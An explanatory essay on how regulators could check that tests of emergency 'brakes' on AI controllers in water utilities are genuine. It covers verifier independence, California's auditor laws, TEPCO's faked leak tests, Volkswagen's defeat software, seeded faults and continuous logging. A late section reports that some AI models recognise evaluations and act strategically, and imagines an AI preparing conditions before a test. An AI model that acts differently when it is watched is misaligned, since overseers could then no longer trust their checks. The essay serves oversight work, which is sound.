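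The worry was reasonable. Before a 2003 test at Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, two Wackenhut guards saw computer simulations of the planned attacks. The Energy Department's inspector general judged the results unreliable.

An AI supplier would be in a similar position if a regulator asked it to choose the faults for a test of its own controller. So would a consultancy that both installs and audits AI controllers. The regulator may need the supplier's help to learn what the AI could plausibly get wrong, but someone other than the supplier should choose the faults and keep the list.

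A regulator also needs money and freedom from political pressure. The US government's centre for assessing AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Few water regulators would have as many AI specialists as the centre, so most would do better to direct tests than to carry them out.

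### A possible division for the waterworks

| Test | Who runs it | Who checks it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button, relays and separate gauge | Utility | Verifier reads the records | Every three months |
| Disconnection and handover on the rig | Utility, told by the supplier what has changed | Verifier chooses some of the conditions | After each update to the AI |
| Full live handover at low load | Utility | Verifier watches | Yearly |
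| Withdrawing an update and closing the maintenance connection | Supplier | One verifier on behalf of all customers | Yearly |
| Joint exercise with many sites | Utilities and supplier, to the regulator's plan | Regulator | Every three years |

The intervals are only illustrative. Under this division, the company designs the routine tests because it knows the equipment, and outsiders check its claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar approach in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which relies on companies to manage their risks and lets government bodies verify what they report. The usual objection is that outsiders will then miss whatever the company has overlooked. The waterworks could reduce that risk by letting the verifier choose some of the test conditions.

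### California's rules for AI auditors

California has gone further than most governments in regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" to join a state register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 creates a higher, optional status, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

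A covered audit checks the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines AI to include systems that influence physical environments, so a utility could hire one of these verifiers to examine its AI controller. But SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire one, and as long as no state law requires operators to test a brake, checking such a test might not count as a covered audit.

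The independence rules are fairly strict. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. A verification organisation can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators weakened this rule to apply only while auditors are working on the audit, so they could join the client as soon as it ends.

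An earlier version of SB 813 included a state commission that would have written minimum and advanced standards for auditors to use in assessing AI, according to an analysis by California State Assembly staff. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still thought it too early for a state scheme of verifiers. Without a common standard, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same brake because one gave staff three minutes to decide to stop the AI and the other gave them five.

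Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls for the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and the register by 1 December 2027. It also directs state officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis". This comes close to the regular, independently checked test that Microsoft's proposal left undefined, but it applies to developers and their models.

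The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and a return to state standards, this time mandatory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reported that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and that the state would license verifiers and could revoke their licences. The report also suggests that the state consider having officials assign verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their full findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

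None of this is binding unless the legislature acts, and even then it would not require the operators of waterworks and power grids to test anything. Much of the scheme would transfer to them, though. The state could require a utility to demonstrate, in front of a verifier assigned by officials, that it can disconnect its AI and keep supplying water.

### Who pays the verifier?

A verifier who depends on a client for future work may hesitate to deliver bad news. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will want to keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, had heard much the same from evaluators who wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’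 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Personal ties can have a similar effect. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and points out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Disclosing these ties counts in METR's favour but does not remove the conflict of interest.

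A firm that verifies tests at waterworks would probably face less pressure to please its clients than one that evaluates models for AI laboratories. If all clients pay the same fee, a firm with 50 utilities as clients loses 2 per cent of its income when one leaves, while a firm with three laboratories loses a third. However, if most of the 50 utilities buy their AI from one supplier, and that supplier recommends verifiers to its customers, the firm again depends heavily on one company's goodwill.

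Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI auditing with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

Good experimental evidence supports changing how auditors are assigned and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal arrangement, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat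 some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fund or from random assignment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than judging whether a safety brake works. A regulator that assigned verifiers at random might send a power grid specialist to a waterworks, so it should choose at random from a list of people who know the kind of plant being tested.

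Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that compulsory audits have a drawback, because organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. That makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements prevent tests done for show. Both could be right about different utilities, since an operator that already tests its brake carefully may resent a compulsory audit, while one that has never tested its brake is unlikely to volunteer for an audit.

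Verifiers also rely on what employees tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever was right, a control-room worker who read about the case might hesitate to tell a verifier that somebody had greased the valve the day before the drill. Utilities could remove that doubt by stating in writing what staff may tell verifiers.

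### Who is liable when a test causes an outage?

An operator that bears the whole cost of a test that goes wrong, but only part of the cost of a failed brake, will test too little. Suppose a live test at the waterworks has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an outage that costs the utility £400,000. The average cost is £4,000 per test, so the utility would save £2,000 a year by testing every two years instead of every year. But the brake's probability of failure on demand would rise from 1 to 2 per cent, by the earlier formula, λT/2. If an emergency occurs every two years, the brake would fail one extra time every 200 years on average.

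If a failure does £10 million of damage to the town, the extra risk has an expected cost of £50,000 a year, far more than the saving. But if the utility would have to pay only £200,000 of that damage, its share of the expected cost is £1,000 a year, and it still saves money overall by testing less.

A regulator could waive penalties for outages during planned tests if the operator followed an agreed plan. The waiver shouldn't cover carelessness, such as starting a test without checking that the reservoir was full. DORA requires outside testers to carry insurance against misconduct and negligence, and requires the bank to limit the harm a test could do. If the regulator chooses the time of the test, the operator should still be able to halt it, as the bank's managers can. Otherwise the operator could fairly argue that the regulator should pay for any damage.

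Lawsuits add another incentive. Under SB 813, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. The audit could also hurt a company, for example if it reported a faulty relay that the company then left in place. Some operators may therefore prefer not to ask for an audit, which is a reason to make audits compulsory.

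### Who should see the results?

A good test report could help an attacker, because it lists the ways into the pumping station and which of them the local controller failed to block. The NRC keeps the details of its force-on-force exercises secret for this reason and gives the public a summary. Under SB 813, verification organisations can leave sensitive material out of their annual reports, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

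Too much secrecy makes poor tests harder to spot. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality. An operator could publish the date and type of each brake test, whether the brake passed, and how long any repairs took, without revealing which connection was open. The regulator would get the full report.

Other operators may need some of the details as well. If a verifier finds the hidden restart link at one waterworks, the other 19 probably have it too. A confidentiality agreement with the first utility could prevent the verifier from warning them, and the supplier might prefer to fix the problem quietly at the next update. The contract should let the verifier tell the regulator about any fault that could exist elsewhere, so the regulator can warn the other operators.

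### Finding people who know both the AI and the plant

Few people understand both machine learning and infrastructure equipment such as water pumps. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Universities and regulators can't match private-sector pay.

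A shortage of qualified verifiers would lengthen the time between visits. Suppose a country has 500 AI controllers in its utilities, and checking each one takes three people two weeks, including the report. Checking them all every year would take 3,000 person-weeks, or 75 people working 40 weeks each. With only 15 qualified people, the verifiers could check 100 controllers a year and would see each one every five years. A supplier that updated its AI every three months would change it 20 times between checks.

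Even a well-funded laboratory can have too few auditors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security specialist called this the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also welcomed the step, but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

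Checking a safety brake is a much smaller job than auditing an AI laboratory. Most of the work at a waterworks needs no knowledge of machine learning, since a pump engineer can tell whether the local controller rejects a command and whether the pressure holds. An AI specialist is needed mainly to judge what an update might change and which mistakes the model is likely to make, and one specialist could serve every site that uses the same product. If the 500 sites used ten products and each product needed one week of AI work a year, the total would be ten weeks a year, plus more after major updates. Engineers who know how to test a live water network without cutting anyone off might then be scarcer than AI specialists, and utilities already employ most of those engineers.

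## How could a regulator tell whether the tests are genuine and effective?

A regulator has to check that a test happened as the operator recorded it and that the test would have exposed any fault in the brake. A test can pass either check and fail the other. The regulator needs complete data and some measurements of its own to check the record. It can check the test's ability to find faults by having someone plant known faults in the brake and counting how many the test finds. It can also compare test results with what happens in real emergencies.

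### The faked leak tests at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) twice faked a leak test in front of a government inspector. The test was of the steel containment vessel around the Unit 1 reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Like a safety brake, the vessel is needed only in an emergency, when it has to hold in radioactive gas. At each periodic inspection, staff pumped nitrogen into the vessel and measured how quickly the pressure fell. To pass, the vessel had to leak no more than 0.348 per cent of its gas a day.

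TEPCO later hired five outside lawyers to investigate. Their report, *原子炉格納容器漏洩率検査に係る問題についての調査結果* (Maeda, Iwabuchi and colleagues, 2002), describes how the vessel was leaking about 2 per cent a day in June 1991. Pipes and cables pass through its wall in about 400 places, and staff searched twice without finding the leak. The evening before the inspector was due, five TEPCO employees, the most senior a department head, decided to feed compressed air into the vessel through a steam pipe. The inspector, who didn't know about the air, measured a leak of 0.098 per cent a day and recorded a pass.

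The vessel leaked again in 1992, at first by 2.5 per cent a day. This time staff found a leaking drain valve but had no time to repair it, so they blocked the pipe beyond it with a metal plate. The pressure still wasn't steady enough, so they fed in air again. An engineer working for the contractor, Hitachi, had calculated that feeding in 0.7 cubic metres an hour would lower the measured leak by 0.145 percentage points. The inspector measured 0.127 per cent and recorded another pass. The engineer later estimated the true leak at about 0.265 per cent. That was within the limit, but only because the plate was holding back a leak that he estimated at 1.6 per cent a day.

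The inspector's readings may all have been accurate, since the pressure was steady. He needed to know what was flowing into the vessel, and nobody was measuring that for him. He also saw only the data that staff collected after the pressure had settled. Hitachi's equipment had recorded data from the earlier hours, but overwrote it at the next inspection.

The fraud came to light through a complaint about something else. In July 2000 a former General Electric worker told the Japanese government that he had been required to sign an inspection report that left out cracks in another part of Unit 1. The next day, according to the official chronology in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), the ministry responsible asked TEPCO to look into the complaint. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, from a group that opposes nuclear power, reports that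 the ministry also gave the company his name. The government made the case public only in August 2002, and the faked leak tests emerged a month later.

The regulator shut Unit 1 for a year. TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The regulator could not file a criminal complaint because the three-year time limit had long expired, The Japan Times reported in *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002).

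The lawyers who made up TEPCO's outside investigation team could reconstruct the events only because a few people had kept notebooks and memos, which the lawyers described as little more than luck. They then had the company screen 205 other leak tests for signs of fraud. The company looked for widely scattered readings, oddly shaped curves and results that differed sharply from those of other years. Eight tests needed a closer look, including one with a suspiciously low leak rate, but the lawyers found no evidence of fraud in any of them.

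A regulator could screen hundreds of brake tests this way with little effort, but the screening can miss a careful fake. A chart in the lawyers' report labels four tests, apparently because their readings were unusually scattered. The four include the faked test of 1991 but not the faked test of 1992. The inquiry also covered only leak tests. Years later, TEPCO admitted faking test operations at another power station in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at n plants*.

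### Cars that recognised the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A laboratory test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and follows a standard pattern of speeds. Because the deception was built into the car, a regulator that repeated the test with its own staff and instruments would have got the same low readings.

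The regulators' first notice of the cheating, in September 2015, covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, raised questions about the cars' emissions in use. The researchers had measured the emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception after the regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

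The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. It told manufacturers it was adding tests to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

### Making a brake test harder to fake

The invented waterworks could cheat in much the same way as TEPCO. Suppose its fallback controller can't hold the pressure in the high district. Before the inspector arrives, a technician quietly opens a valve from a neighbouring part of the network, then closes it after the test. Every pressure gauge reads correctly. But if customers in the district use 50 cubic metres during the test and only 35 pass through the booster pumps, the other 15 came by a route that isn't in the test record. An inspector should therefore ask for flows as well as pressures.

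Maeda and colleagues recommended that TEPCO keep all the data from the moment staff start filling the vessel until the official test begins. The waterworks could go further and log its pumps, valves and pressures all year, so that each test is a marked section of a longer record. If it logged only the tests it chose to report, it could repeat a failed test until the brake passed and report only the pass. A brake that fails half the time has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

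The utility can also make the log hard to alter without detection. Every night, its software calculates a short code from the day's entries and the previous day's code, then sends it to the regulator. If somebody later changed one reading from March, the recalculated codes for that day and every day after it would no longer match the regulator's copies. The regulator needs to store only a few characters a day. The codes don't prove that the original readings were right, so they wouldn't reveal a faulty or misplaced gauge.

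Surprise visits give the operator less time to prepare. TEPCO's staff had 17 hours between their evening meeting and the official test. A surprise containment test would have been impractical because one takes two or three days, but the first steps of a brake test take less than ten minutes. If the law allows the regulator onto the site, an inspector could arrive on a quiet afternoon, choose a sensor to freeze and ask the shift on duty to respond. The utility should be able to refuse when the reservoir is low or a pump is out of service, but must log the refusal and the reason.

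The measurements that raised questions about Volkswagen's cars came from instruments the company didn't control, in conditions it hadn't chosen. Similarly, a verifier at the waterworks could attach its own pressure logger to a hydrant in the high district for a few months. The logger would record pressure on ordinary days, during tests and during any real emergency stops. If the utility's gauges matched the logger during tests but not at other times, the verifier would know to investigate the discrepancy.

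Employees and contractors may know about a fraud that no instrument would reveal. At least ten people at TEPCO and its contractor took part in or knew about the faked tests, and the man whose complaint started the scandal had also worked for a contractor. A regulator needs a way for them to report concerns without going through the operator. It should keep their names to itself and send its own inspectors instead of asking the company to investigate itself. The lawyers also advised TEPCO to go easier on employees who had spoken openly at some cost to themselves or handed over notebooks, without which there would have been little to investigate.

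### Planting faults to see whether the test finds them

An honest record may describe a test that couldn't have found much. A verifier can measure what a test detects by seeding faults, or introducing them deliberately. At the waterworks, the verifier could disconnect a stop wire on the rig, freeze a sensor, or lengthen the permitted gap between "all is well" signals. It could also leave the local controller in test mode or delete the fallback rule for one valve. Technicians then run their normal test without knowing which fault, if any, is there. Some runs should contain no fault, because otherwise a technician who reported a problem every time would appear to catch every seeded fault.

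The share of seeded faults that the test finds is an estimate of its coverage, the share of all faults it would find, but a small sample makes this estimate imprecise. A test with coverage C has a Cⁿ chance of finding all n seeded faults. With a coverage of 86 per cent, it has a 5 per cent chance of finding 20 out of 20. A regulator who sees that result can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the coverage exceeds 86 per cent.

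The table gives this lower limit for several results. The last column shows what the earlier coverage formula gives for that limit, with the same failure rate, yearly tests and ten-year service life.

| Seeded faults found | Coverage exceeds (95% confidence) | Probability of failure on demand at that coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 72% | 0.035 |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 0.023 |
| 26 of 26 | 89% | 0.020 |
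| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.014 |

The waterworks needs a figure of 0.02 or less. Coverage of 90 per cent would be enough, but if a test finds 18 out of 20 faults, the regulator can't rule out that its true coverage is much lower. Finding all 20 still falls slightly short, while 26 out of 26 is just enough. To support a claim of 95 per cent coverage, the test has to find 59 out of 59 faults, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one.

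At half an hour each, 59 faults would take about 30 hours on the rig. Twenty waterworks with the same brake and test procedure could share the work by seeding three different faults each. When a test misses a fault, the utility should improve the test and then try it on new faults, because repeating the old ones would show only that the utility had learned to catch those particular faults.

All these figures depend on the seeded faults being a fair sample of real ones, which is hard to establish. Evidence from software is moderately encouraging. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73 per cent of these faults, sets of tests that caught the fault were also better at catching small artificial errors. The study found no such link for the other 27 per cent. It also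 didn't cover the wires, valves and people that a brake depends on, where testers may not think of every fault to seed. Before the Buncefield fire, for example, they might not have thought to seed a missing padlock.

Suppose the verifier's list represents only half of the faults that occur. If the test finds 95 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the rest, the verifier will measure 95 per cent coverage when the true figure is about 68 per cent. A verifier can reduce this error by drawing faults at random from repair records, the supplier's list of past software errors and incidents at other sites, and by including common faults more often than rare ones. The list will still omit faults that nobody has seen yet.

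A forgotten seeded fault could disable the brake, so most seeding should take place on the rig. When faults are seeded on the live network, the fallback controller should run the pumps until a second person has confirmed against the verifier's list that every fault is gone.

### How nuclear inspectors check tests

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has inspectors at each nuclear power station all year. They watch some of the regular tests of safety equipment, known as surveillance tests, and review the records of others. The inspectors choose which tests to examine themselves, favouring the equipment that matters most in an accident. They check that the pass mark agrees with the plant's safety analysis, that the measuring instruments were accurate, and that staff returned the equipment to working order afterwards.

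They also look for what the NRC calls "preconditioning", which means preparing equipment in a way that could hide its real condition, such as greasing a valve just before a test. Some preparation is legitimate, such as lubricating a diesel engine to avoid needless wear, so inspectors have to judge each case. At the waterworks, inspectors could compare the maintenance log with the test dates. If someone always services the stop relays the day before a test, the utility should move the service to the day after.

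Power companies also send the NRC performance indicators every quarter. One of them, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, covers equipment such as emergency generators and backup cooling pumps. It combines how long the equipment was out of service with how often it failed to start or run, and weights both by how much they add to the risk of reactor damage. The NRC gives each result a colour from green to red, and anything worse than green can lead to extra inspections. Companies calculate the figures themselves, but inspectors compare them with plant records.

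A water regulator couldn't station inspectors at every pumping station, and it has no agreed risk model for calculating such weights. It could still collect simpler figures, such as how many hours each brake was out of service and how many repairs were overdue. Like the generators' success rate described earlier, the NRC's index combines results from tests and real emergencies, but companies must separately report most real activations of safety systems.

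### Comparing tests with real emergencies

Suppose 20 waterworks use the same brake. Each tests it every quarter and needs it in an emergency about once every two years. After three years, they have had 240 tests and about 30 emergencies. If the brake failed in two tests and three emergencies, its failure rate was about 0.8 per cent in tests and 10 per cent in emergencies. If it were equally reliable in both, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 1 time in 100. The regulator would have good reason to think that the tests are too easy or leave something out.

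The comparison works only if the utilities record the same things both times, such as how long staff took to decide and how far the pressure fell. The three failures might then turn out to have a common cause, such as all happening at night.

Counting activations still misses the times when the brake should have been used but wasn't. If the AI slowly drained a reservoir and staff blamed a burst pipe, there would be no emergency stop to count. The regulator would have to find such cases among ordinary incident reports, which may not mention that an AI was running the pumps.

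PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, raised this problem in written evidence to Parliament on the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It pointed out that the reporting rules are based on an incident's effects, such as how many people lost service and for how long. If an AI caused the incident in an unfamiliar way, people might not recognise the pattern before the same system failed somewhere else. The group proposed making new kinds of machine-learning failure reportable, even when harm was prevented. Each report would describe the AI system and its part in the incident, and the national cyber incident team would send technical details to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

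Including prevented harm is useful because a brake that works leaves little damage to report. But the proposal covers only types of failure that the sector hasn't seen before. A utility might therefore not have to report that its brake worked in a tenth emergency of a familiar kind, even though the regulator needs to count such successes to calculate a failure rate. A simpler rule would require utilities to report every unplanned disconnection of an AI controller, whatever the cause or outcome.

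The same evidence includes a proposal much closer to Microsoft's. Operators would periodically test whether they can disable an AI system and keep essential services running without it, then report the results to the regulator. The Commons passed the bill without such a duty.

### AI that may recognise a test

Some general-purpose AI models can recognise a test without anyone programming them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. An update to the previous edition, which PauseAI UK quotes, reported "strategic behaviour" by some systems during evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how such a model will behave at other times.

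This matters less for a narrow controller like the ones at Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi chemical plant, because its training gave it no reason to learn what a test is. Such a controller may still behave differently during tests because the utility holds them on quiet afternoons, when the network is easy to run. Its supplier could also deliberately program it to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Varying the time and conditions of the tests helps with both problems. A utility that builds its controller on a general-purpose model has more reason to worry, and should keep its test plans where the model can't read them.

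The best protection is a brake that works without the AI's cooperation. A relay that cuts the connection between the AI and the pumps works the same whether or not the AI knows it is a test. The tester also doesn't have to wait for the AI to misbehave. At the waterworks, an engineer can freeze a sensor's reading to test the alarm, or send harmful commands to the local controller on the rig to see whether it rejects them.

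The AI can still make a test easier by leaving the reservoir fuller than usual beforehand. A regulator can check for this in the continuous log. Suppose the reservoir is on average 70 per cent full in the hour before a test but 45 per cent at the same hour on other days. The AI may have recognised the test, or a careful supervisor may have filled the reservoir just in case. Either way, the test gave the fallback controller an easier start than an emergency would.

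### Penalties that reward easy tests

A regulator that punishes every failed test gives operators a reason to choose tests they will pass. Suppose two waterworks each have a brake with four hidden faults. The first runs a demanding test, finds three faults and repairs them. The second only presses the stop button and checks that a light comes on, so it finds none. A ranking by test results would put the second waterworks first, although its brake still has all four faults.

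TEPCO's staff were under this kind of pressure. The lawyers found that the company wanted Unit 1 running before the summer peak in electricity use, and that the leak test had never failed before. Staff also believed that a leak made no real difference to safety, because no accident had ever required the containment vessel. Yet admitting a problem could mean only a short delay. In March 1996, when the vessel of Unit 2 was leaking too much, the manager in charge told the inspector that he wanted to postpone the test. The contractor found the leak that same day, and the inspection went ahead two days later.

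The regulator should therefore reserve its penalties for missing tests, false records and faults that stay unrepaired. Similarly, when a company finds a minor violation itself and adds it to its list of problems to fix, the NRC usually records the violation without issuing a formal citation. But if operators never faced consequences for failures, they could run a poor brake for years and report it faithfully. A reasonable compromise would be for the regulator to let a utility report a new fault without penalty, but to act if the fault returns or the repair is late. The fallback controller should run the pumps until the brake works again.

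Seeded faults also let the regulator judge the test separately from the brake. The waterworks that only pressed the button would miss most of the seeded faults and score poorly, however many passes it had recorded.

Emergency stops need the same treatment. PauseAI UK warned that an operator without a fallback has a reason to keep a faulty AI running, because cutting off the service does immediate and visible harm. Even with a good fallback, control-room staff may hesitate to stop the AI if every stop counts against them in the utility's statistics. The regulator should treat a mistaken stop that caused no harm as useful practice, unless stops become so frequent that staff begin to ignore the alarms.

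### An evidence file for the waterworks

The utility could keep everything the regulator needs in one file. The table sets out what it might contain.

| Part of the file | What the utility records | What should make an inspector suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the brake | Every pump, valve and route for commands, and what controls each after a stop | Equipment or connections that no test covers |
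| Pass marks | Each limit, with the calculation behind it and the date it was set | A limit that became looser shortly before a test |
| Changes | Versions of the AI and the fallback rules, new sensors, altered limits | An update with no new test |
| Tests | Raw logs of every attempt, including failed and postponed ones, with conditions at the start and what staff knew beforehand | Gaps in the log, or tests that always take place on a quiet afternoon |
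| Takeover by staff | Results of drills and hours of manual running, by shift | The same few people in every drill |
| Outside measurements | Readings from the verifier's own instruments | Differences from the utility's gauges |
| Seeded faults | The verifier's list, what the test found and missed, and proof that someone removed each fault | The same faults every year |
| Real emergencies | Every unplanned stop, with the same measurements as in a test, and any occasion when staff should have used the brake but didn't | Worse results than in tests |
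| Repairs | Dates when staff found, fixed and retested each fault | Late repairs, or a fault that keeps coming back |
| Claim | The failure rate the utility believes it has achieved, where the figure comes from, what remains untested, and a director's signature | A low rate based only on a run of passes |

A well-run utility already has most of this in some form, though often spread across several departments. The full file may be a burden for a small company, so the regulator could supply a template and accept automatic logs in place of written reports.

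An inspector with one day on site could choose one test and trace it through the file. Suppose that in the live handover on 12 May, an alarm sounded 70 seconds after an engineer froze the sensor. Staff ordered the stop two minutes later, and the fallback controller was running every pump and valve within 41 seconds. These times are all within the limits. The utility's separate gauge in the high district never read below 2.6 bar, but the verifier's logger on a nearby hydrant recorded 1.8 bar, below the safe minimum of 2. Both readings could be right if the hydrant is 8 metres higher up the hill than the gauge, because water pressure falls by about 1 bar for every 10 metres of height. In that case, the utility's gauge is in the wrong place, and homes at the top of the hill could lose their water while the control room still shows a safe pressure.
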